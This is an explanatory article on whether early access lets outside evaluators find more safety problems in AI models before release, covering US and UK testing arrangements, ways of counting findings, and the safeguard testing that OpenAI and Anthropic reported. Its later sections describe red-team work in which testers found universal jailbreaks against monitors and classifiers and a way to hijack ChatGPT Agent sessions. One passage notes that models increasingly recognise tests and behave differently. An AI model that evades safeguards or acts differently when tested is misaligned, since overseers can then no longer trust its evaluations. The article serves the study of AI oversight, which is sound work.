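# Whether Early Access for Outside Evaluators Changes How Many Safety Problems Are Found Before an AI Model Is Released

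## Who tests a model before its release, and on what terms

In pre-release testing by outsiders, a company that builds an AI model lets someone outside the company test it before the public can use it. The outsider may be a government institute, a non-profit or a consulting firm, and some people have proposed that competitors do it too. The first formal American agreements for such testing date from August 2024, and by mid-2026 five large American companies had signed one. Supporters expect outsiders to catch dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that the company's own staff missed. It is a separate question whether outsiders do this, how often, and whether they need access before the release to do it.

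### From training to release

To train a model, computers adjust billions of numerical settings until its output is useful. Further training then shapes how the model treats its users. The developer, or lab, saves copies called checkpoints along the way. Checkpoints matter to outside testing because the copy a reviewer examines one week may differ from the copy customers get the next, if the developer has trained it further or put new filters around it.

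The developer's own staff test the model first. Some tests measure what it can do in fields such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. If the model is very capable in a dangerous field, the developer adds safeguards, which are training, filters and monitoring to prevent misuse. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the process in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* as repeated testing and fixing before the developer decides whether to release the model.

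Outside evaluators tend to be brought in shortly before a model's release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before the public release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the model Astra but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

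The developer decides whether to release the model. It usually publishes a system card with the model, which reports the tests and their results but often gives few details of how the testers reached them. After release, the developer monitors the model through its own records of use, and everyone else does so by using the product. Most outside assessment happens at this stage, and early access is the exception. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observed that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products.

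### The reviewers and what they can see

Government evaluators are state bodies that test AI models. The two main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its known agreements with developers carry the older names. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations and concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That focus would mostly exclude a model's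 tendency to flatter or mislead users.

The problems a reviewer can find depend on the access the developer provides. Ordinary access means the interface that customers will later use, including its safeguards. A reviewer with this access can look for ways past the safeguards, but when the model refuses a question about a pathogen, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model could have answered correctly without the safeguards. To test that, the reviewer needs a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers frequently provide such versions to CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Reviewers cannot use these versions to test any safeguards that have been removed.

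Developers can also share internal documents and tools. The AI Security Institute said Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access that included non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which spares a reviewer from guessing at the design. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits and place the best current practice at the lowest level. The second level would require more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. They consider the top two levels, at which an auditor could begin to rule out deception by the company, not yet feasible.

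Independent evaluators are non-government organisations that test other companies' models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen worldwide. They work under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes one such contract, which can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

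In October 2026 Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it keeps a right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major. Both companies have also moved towards "embedded" evaluators with employee-like access. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing.

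Rival review is when one developer tests the safety of a competitor's model. Competitors have the staff and computing power to do it well, but they also have strong commercial reasons to keep each other out. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a standing arrangement in 2026, as The Information reported in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Rai (2026) summarised the draft terms in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Each company would have access to the other's commercially available models through an API, the programming interface that business customers use, and neither would keep the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, adds that the terms excluded unreleased models.

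On September 22, Rai described the talks between OpenAI and Anthropic as still open. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. Under the deal, each company would have tested the other's AI without early access.

### American and British arrangements

The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Britain's institute grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and has agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to test their models before release, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. Google DeepMind later agreed, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google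 DeepMind*, to deepen that work and share more technical information. The British institute's access depends on the companies' consent.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow work in classified settings. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major American labs were taking part and that CAISI still lacked a permanent basis in law. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That figure does not show how many problems were found, and NIST did not separate tests done before release from those done after.

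President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2. It asks agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The public release may come later still. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, Lawfare reported, and the signed version put the review with the national security establishment instead of the civilian standards office that had done the testing until then.

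Officials finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they previewed it to a selected group of companies and that more than 25 organisations wrote to ask for its release. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government's reviewers do with their 30 days.

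On paper, none of these reviewers can block a release. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or clearance for a new model. No law requires developers to submit to independent evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) pointed out that the big companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A rival lab would have whatever rights its contract gave it.

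The US government has nonetheless stopped models by other means. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable, which took them off the market for a time, and it pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, PYMNTS reported. OpenAI confirmed the restriction on June 26, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Neither step shows that pre-release testing had found a problem. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* explained that the action against Anthropic came after deployment and followed no formal testing process; the trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. For government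 reviewers, that description fits the summer's events better than the order's wording does.

In autumn 2026, companies promised more outside review, while the public evaluator became weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on September 29 on internal controls, external audits and board oversight. The signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. At a meeting on December 3, they agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditor is to "monitor model safety", but none of the milestones Reuters listed requires the auditor to see a model before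 its release.

CAISI had no permanent leader in November, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. By August, CAISI had stopped publicly reporting how safely particular models performed, and anyone counting findings would need those reports. The AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST was still issuing the centre's draft guidance in early December.

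A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10 would require developers to give the NSA access to models before release for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. The bill has gone to committee, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. New York launched a state testing programme the same month. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the programme's researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, which rules out unreleased models.

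In every arrangement described so far, the developer picks its reviewer or deals with the same government body each time. Under rotating review, a developer's reviewer would change from one model to the next, by a set order or by lot. A developer could not choose a friendly reviewer, and no reviewer would depend on one client for long. No developer was known to use rotating review in September 2026, and the milestones that the accord's signers agreed in December do not include it. Elon Musk has proposed that competing labs test each other's models before release, but his proposal sets no order of turns. By his own account in La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, the other labs had not accepted it. Brundage and colleagues recommend milder protections, including standard terms that keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor and cooling-off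 periods for people who move between labs and audit firms.

### Two comparisons

Does early access for outside evaluators raise the number of safety problems found before a release? Two different comparisons can hide in that sentence.

One comparison is between outside review and no outside review. For a single model, it compares the problems the developer's staff would have found alone by release day with those the staff and an outside reviewer find together. The difference is the additional findings, which are problems found before release that nobody would have found by then without the outside reviewer. A problem that both report does not count, and neither does one the outsider reports first if the staff would have found it themselves before release.

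In the other comparison, the same people test the model with the same access and for the same number of hours, either before its release or after it. It makes more sense to compare how many problems each review finds in total, and how long the public was exposed to them, than to count the problems found by release day, since that count is zero by definition for the later review. Suppose a reviewer finds five faults in the two weeks before a launch, all of them new to the developer, and would have found the same five in the two weeks after. Outside review has then added five problems to the record, none of them because of early access. But early access has let the developer start on the five repairs sooner, while it could still retrain the model or delay the release.

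Reviewing a model after its release has advantages. The reviewer can test the version customers use, while thousands of users are also trying things. Outside review before release could therefore find more problems or fewer than outside review afterward, and evidence that outsiders find problems the developer misses does not settle which. If OpenAI and Anthropic had gone ahead with their deal and found faults in each other's commercial models, they would have shown that a competitor can find such problems, but not whether it needs access before release to do so.

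Finding more problems also does not necessarily make a model safer, because a developer that learns of a fault may fix it, disclose it, delay the release or go ahead regardless. A careful developer that expects a tough reviewer may test harder beforehand, leaving fewer problems to find than a careless developer would. Test results may not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure tests reveal much outside their own settings, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise a test and behave accordingly. Much of CAISI's work measures abilities. Its staff may establish that a model with its safeguards removed can carry out a difficult cyberattack. The developer needs to know this, but whether it is a safety problem in the released product depends on how well the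 safeguards hold.

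## How to count the problems that outside review adds

Counting the problems that outside review adds requires knowing which reports describe the same problem and which problems the developer would have found by release day anyway. Working out what the developer would have found is always partly a guess, because an outsider's report changes what the developer's staff look for next. Deciding what counts as one problem is simpler, but still harder than it sounds.

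### One weakness, one finding or twenty

Suppose a model gives wrong doses whenever someone asks about medicine for a child. One reviewer asks about twenty medicines and files twenty reports, while another notices the pattern and files one. Both have found the same weakness, which a single repair might remove.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which payment depended on what counted as a problem. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people filed 200 reports on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges wanted evidence of systematic flaws, meaning that the model failed across a class of requests, but many participants submitted single prompts that had drawn one harmful answer. To keep them interested, the judges began to pay $50 for a good single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could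 then mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks. The number of reports that earned a prize could therefore change with the payment rules, even if the model stayed the same.

Different reviewers also report the same problems. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven AI models searched the core of the Windows operating system for security flaws and submitted 334 reports. These came down to 248 findings, apparently counting a bug once for each model that found it. The findings were in 154 functions, or blocks of code, but a function can contain more than one flaw, so 154 is not an exact count of flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a steeper drop in a study by the security company Echo. Three AI models produced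 446 raw findings in three open-source projects, and 121 remained after Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and issues that no attacker could reach.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents find bugs across whole software projects, counts two reports as the same bug if repairing the cause of either one would also repair the other. This rule works well for ordinary software, where a repair changes particular lines of code. It is harder to apply to an AI model, because one round of retraining can remove several unrelated faults or bring back an old one.

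### What counts as a flaw

People need to agree on what to count before they can merge duplicates. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for reporting flaws in AI systems. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have hurt anyone yet. If it leads to a real event involving harm, loss or a policy violation, that event is an incident. Safety engineers call conditions that may lead to an incident a hazard, and security professionals call them a vulnerability.

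At DEF CON, a flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. The organisers deliberately put claims in OLMo's documentation that no model could meet, so participants had plenty to disprove. Under both definitions, a developer that promises more than a competitor will have more flaws, even if their models are identical. A dangerous ability is likewise a flaw only if some policy forbids it.

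Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that some accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents. Google's programme recognises four kinds of prompt attack and accepts reports of three. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Some flaws affect models from several companies, and a researcher who finds one has to report it to each company separately. The same flaw can therefore be counted by five companies, or by only one if the researcher doesn't report it to the others.

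FLARE-AI would accept reports of flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. Researchers would state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the system would send the same machine-readable report to every recipient they select. Shared records would make duplicates across companies easier to spot, but a researcher could still file twenty reports on one weakness. A system that accepts more kinds of problems will also show higher totals.

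### Reports, real problems and repairs

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an unusually complete set of counts for flaws that an AI model found in other people's software. The company scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with its model Claude Mythos Preview, and the counts are as of May 2026.

| What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
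| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among the checked ones | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that kept a high or critical rating | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that maintainers had heard about | 530 |
| Of these, flaws with a patch | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them. In July, Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reported that the security firm VulnCheck could match only 126 of the project's findings to entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A press release could accurately quote either 23,019 or 75. The relevant measure of whether outsiders find more is the number of distinct, real problems that were new to the developer. The number of repairs depends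 on the developer's speed as well as the reviewer's skill.

Severity matters because a single universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, can be worse than fifty rude replies. A simple total would rank the reviewer who found the rude replies higher. Ratings also depend on who makes them. People checked 1,752 flaws that Anthropic's model had rated high or critical, and only 62% kept such a rating. When Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) combined records from several software projects for *Taking Stock*, they found that organisations define severity levels somewhat differently. They therefore left out most of the less serious flaws, which made their data more reliable but less general.

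Counting fixed problems can also be misleading. *X.js* (2026), a study of security flaws in packages for the programming platform Node.js, looked for advisories about a class of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package. These made up 125 of 278 advisories in 2026, or 45%, compared with at most 10% in any year through 2024. One package accounted for 50 of the 125. The earlier patches had blocked the original attacks, so each would have counted as a success in a tally of patches, but they had not removed the wider weakness, if there was one.

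### The expected gain from a second reviewer

Say the developer finds problem i before release with probability pᵢ, and an outsider working independently finds it with probability qᵢ. The chance that the outsider finds it and the developer does not is qᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Adding this up over all the problems in the model gives the expected number of additional findings:

expected additional findings = Σ qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

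These are probabilities because what a search finds depends partly on luck. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), AI models tried to rediscover 95 real software flaws. On average, a single pass found 68% of what the same model found in four identical passes.

If the developer and the outsider would each find a problem nine times in ten, that problem adds 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, to the total. If the developer would find a second problem one time in ten and the outsider three times in ten, it adds 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The outsider is a third as likely to find the second problem as the first, but contributes three times as much by looking for it. A skilled reviewer who looks where the developer has already looked therefore adds little. To account for severity, one can weight each term before adding.

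In practice the two searches are rarely independent, so qᵢ should be replaced by the chance that the outsider finds a problem given that the developer missed it, which is often much lower. For example, in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 265 past code changes, each of which had introduced a known flaw into software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol found 148 of the flaws in an ordinary coding set-up. The same model in a specialised security set-up found 126, only nine of which the first set-up had missed. If the searches had been independent and all the flaws equally easy to find, about 56 would have been new.

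A newer model, GPT-6 sol, found 202 flaws, including 58 that GPT-5.6 sol had missed. It is less clear whether a reviewer helps merely by being different. In *HoF-Bench*, one pass by each of four leading models found an expected 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four passes by the best single model.

### How often searchers find the same flaw

Security researchers have studied this overlap, which they call rediscovery, for two decades, usually to work out whether someone else will find a flaw that a government keeps secret. Herr and colleagues review the older estimates. Andy Ozment found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, Finifter and colleagues found 4.6% for the Chrome browser, and a RAND Corporation study found 5.76% over a year.

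Their own figure was higher. More than one party had reported 12.7% of the more than 2,600 mostly serious flaws they studied. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.4% for the encryption library OpenSSL, based on two flaws out of 57. The rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher in the first version of the study. They fell when the researchers added newly accessible records and removed duplicates that came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting twice.

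All these rates are probably lower than the true overlap. Once a flaw is public, hardly anyone has a reason to report it again, so the records include only rediscoveries made between the first report and the public notice. Still, if around nine in ten serious flaws have a single reporter, an extra searcher has a lot of room to find something new.

The closest parallel to early access comes from Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They compared flaws in development versions of two browsers, which mainly testers use, with flaws in the stable versions released to everyone. In Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, searchers rediscovered 4.3% of the flaws in development versions and 8.6% of those in stable versions. But the stable versions had more outside reporters (1,297 against 198), and their flaws stayed open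 longer (81 days on average against 12). In Firefox, the development versions had the higher rate, 12.4% against 9.3%, even though they had fewer outside reporters. The researchers conclude that flaws are easier to find in development versions. They also found that rediscoveries cluster soon after the first report, which suggests that a few flaws are easy to find while many others can stay hidden for years. If AI models are similar, an early reviewer will first find the easy problems, which the developer is most likely to find without help.

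The study's comparison of insiders and outsiders is more favorable to outside review. The two groups reported significantly different mixes of flaws in both browsers, by type, severity and affected component. In Chromium, for example, memory buffer errors were the most common type among internal reports, at 32.5%, while outsiders most often reported the use of expired pointers. This difference makes it more likely that many of the outsiders' findings were additional, though it does not prove that Google's staff would have missed them.

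AI tools may be changing how much different searchers' findings overlap. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Echo's study seems to show the opposite. Of its 121 issues, only one appeared in all three models' results, and 100 appeared in just one model's results. But Echo used models from three different companies and let them search whole projects, whereas Torvalds was describing many people using the same few tools. Paina and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the bugs that human maintainers fixed, even within the same type of bug. If a lab and its outside reviewer both let the same AI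 model do most of the searching, they may well find and miss the same problems.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate, as given in *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the number of animals caught both times. The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the number of flaws in a model.

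Here is an invented example. A developer finds 40 problems in its model, an outside reviewer finds 25, and 10 problems are on both lists. The outsider has added 15. It also found 10 of the developer's 40, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all problems, then its 25 must be a quarter of the total:

40 × 25 / 10 = 100

Together they have found 55, so about 45 remain.

This arithmetic works only if neither search influences the other. Suppose that the developer gives the outsider its list of 40 before the outsider starts, much as Anthropic has shared known vulnerabilities with government testers. The outsider sensibly looks elsewhere, and the overlap falls to 2. The estimate rises to 40 × 25 / 2 = 500, even though the model is no worse than before and the outsider has been more useful, since 23 of its 25 findings are new. Chapman's standard correction for small numbers gives 96 in the first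 case and 354 in the second, which is a smaller increase but just as misleading.

The method also works only if every problem is equally easy to find. Suppose a model has 100 problems. Two reviewers both find the 20 obvious ones, and each has a one-in-ten chance of finding any of the other 80. Each reviewer will find about 28 problems, and about 21 will be on both lists. The estimate is then below 40, which is much too low, whereas sharing a list makes the estimate too high.

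The formula can be checked on real data from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which has a known total of 265 flaws. For GPT-5.6 sol in its two set-ups, the formula gives a total of 148 × 126 / 117, or about 159. The two searches found 157 flaws between them, so they missed 108, while the estimate implies they missed about two. The estimate is also too low for GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 sol, at about 208. Together they found 206 flaws and missed 59. All eight models combined missed 23 flaws, where independent searches with the same success rates would have missed fewer than one. The researchers cannot tell whether these 23 were harder to find, whether the models' shared training data left them with the same gaps, or whether the grading was too strict.

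More reviewers would improve the estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate in software inspection at four reviewers, but a developer with one outside reviewer has only two, counting itself. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method also requires separate counts of the problems that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found. A system card that gives only the outside reviewer's total therefore doesn't provide enough information for even a crude estimate. Judging by the evidence from software, a low estimate of the remaining problems is not a reason for reassurance, and an estimate of several hundred may mean only that the reviewers divided up the work.

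### When the count goes up

If an outside evaluator reports 25 problems in one model and 60 in its successor, the new model may be worse. The evaluator may also have better tools or more time, or may have started to count every bad answer separately.

Better tools can greatly increase the number of problems found. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The browser itself is very unlikely to have become ten times worse in two versions. Across the industry, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high or critical flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The research group Epoch AI,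 which compiled the figures, attributed the increase to AI-driven discovery.

In the study by Paina and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna searched the same 20 projects at different effort settings and reported 2,027 bugs at the lowest and 6,636 at the highest. At the lowest setting it found 5.3% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, and at the highest it found 17.3%. But more reports did not always mean more of those bugs were found. Muse Spark 1.3 made 8,372 reports and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 5,019, yet they found almost the same share, 15.9% and 15.2%. When other AI models checked the reports, they confirmed 64–73% of those from Muse Spark and two more models, compared with 89–95% for the rest.

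It is sometimes unclear why the number of flaws found has risen. *X.js* suggests that AI may have caused the surge in repeated flaws both by helping people find flaws and by helping them write software, so the surge could reflect better searching, worse code, or both. A reviewer can check whether a new AI model is worse than the last one by running the same tests on both, with the same effort and the same counting rule.

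## What government evaluators have found

Most public information about the problems government evaluators find comes from the companies whose models had them. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account on September 12, 2025, and OpenAI has reported more in the system cards for its later models. The companies describe the kinds of flaws in some detail, but they rarely say how many were found or whether the evaluator found them before or after release.

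### OpenAI's two projects in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In the first, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software on a user's behalf, and the August release of the model GPT-5.

OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. UK AISI staff could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find weaknesses, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and UK AISI would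 attack them again.

The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system and configuration faults that let harmful content past it. Some reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in OpenAI's policy enforcement, and some to further training of its classifiers, the smaller models that sort dangerous content from harmless. OpenAI did not say whether every report led to a fix.

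"More than a dozen" is a count of reports, and one report may cover several flaws. The count also can't be split into findings before and after release, because OpenAI set up the work as a continuing collaboration not tied to one launch. For example, a report from UK AISI in late July about a weakness in both products would have come after ChatGPT Agent's release but before GPT-5's.

It is also unclear how many of these weaknesses OpenAI would have found without help. Its other safeguard testing took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, and OpenAI did not say how much the results overlapped with UK AISI's. But OpenAI probably didn't know about UK AISI's later attacks, because they had to get past safeguards it had just strengthened in response to the earlier ones. Some may still have been variations on a weakness it had only partly repaired. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated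 techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many alarms that an ordinary user would probably have been caught and banned.

In the second project, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and found two that OpenAI called novel. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but its staff then found a way around those protections that worked about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

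CAISI apparently found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its release, when people were already using it. CAISI had early access, but according to OpenAI, it used that access to learn how the system was built and attacked the released version later. OpenAI did not say when CAISI reported the flaws, so outsiders cannot work out how long users were exposed.

The case is good evidence that outsiders can find serious flaws a developer has missed, but much weaker evidence that early access helps. CAISI may have found the flaws sooner because its staff already knew the system, or it may have needed only the released product and enough time. OpenAI described no comparable team that started on release day, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

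In its post, OpenAI says CAISI had wrongly thought the flaws unexploitable. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarises that post but attributes the misjudgement to OpenAI's own engineers. That would mean OpenAI already knew about the flaws and CAISI's contribution was to show how serious they were.

### Anthropic's parallel account

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of work. Both institutes tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were deployed. They had access to models with every level of protection from none to full, and to the classifiers' scores, which showed how close an attempt had come to succeeding.

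Anthropic wrote that government testers found "a range of vulnerabilities" both before and after deployment. It gave no total but described five examples, three of which involved universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched the weaknesses in one example and improved its detection or filtering in response to two others. Another, a sophisticated universal jailbreak, led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking one attack. It was still working on the last example when it published the account.

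That restructuring may be the most valuable result in either company's account, although it would count as only one finding. If the testers found the jailbreak before release, it would also strongly support early access, because a developer can rebuild a safeguard more easily before customers depend on it. Anthropic did not date any of the five examples or say which institute was responsible for each.

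Anthropic had given the testers a record of vulnerabilities it knew about, so they probably spent little time rediscovering them. Their findings were therefore more likely to be new to the company, though its staff might have found some of them before release anyway. According to Anthropic, its public bug bounty programmes, which pay anyone who reports a flaw, bring in many varied reports, while expert teams like the institutes are better at finding complex and subtle attacks.

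The UK AI Security Institute could have supplied the missing numbers, but its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gave no count of its own and referred readers to the two companies' posts.

### Safeguard tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The 2026 system cards are more useful for judging early access because they link the institutes' findings to particular releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that both institutes tested the model's hacking abilities before its release on April 23, 2026. Each received one checkpoint representative of the launch version and another that refused fewer hacking requests.

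UK AISI also tested the safeguards against malicious hacking. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak that got the model to give forbidden answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards stopped the attack before OpenAI released the model, because the version UK AISI received had a configuration problem.

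This is one serious finding with a clear place in the timeline, which the 2025 accounts do not provide. It is less certain that the problem was fixed. OpenAI reported that its final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from its other external testing campaigns, but it could not report the same confirmation from UK AISI.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 broadly available on July 9, after a limited preview that the US government had requested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing by UK AISI. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

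In every round of testing, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, often within hours, that got the model to help with hacking. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without appearing to make the model less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. OpenAI did not publish the number of rounds or jailbreaks.

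OpenAI had itself run an automated search for such jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. With the safeguards on, the best attack from that search initially completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but none after further work on the safeguards. Four private testing organisations also looked for universal jailbreaks for more than a month, starting on June 3, with similar access to the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI said it had dealt with all of their findings before launch.

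UK AISI still broke the safeguards in every round, which is the best public evidence that a government evaluator finds problems a developer would otherwise miss. This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI did not say whether the private testers found any of the same jailbreaks, and a fifth private team might have done as well as UK AISI. UK AISI expected similar jailbreaks to exist, which also suggests that at least some of its findings were different ways of exploiting a weakness that OpenAI had not removed.

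### Results about abilities and behaviour

Many of the institutes' published results are about what a model can do or tends to do, not about flaws in its safeguards. For example, according to OpenAI, CAISI found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on hacking challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. When CAISI's experts probed it directly, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that an expert would need 20 hours for the same attack. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had completed it.

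GPT-5.5 had passed 93% of OpenAI's own network simulations, so UK AISI's result was a second measurement of an ability that OpenAI had already seen.
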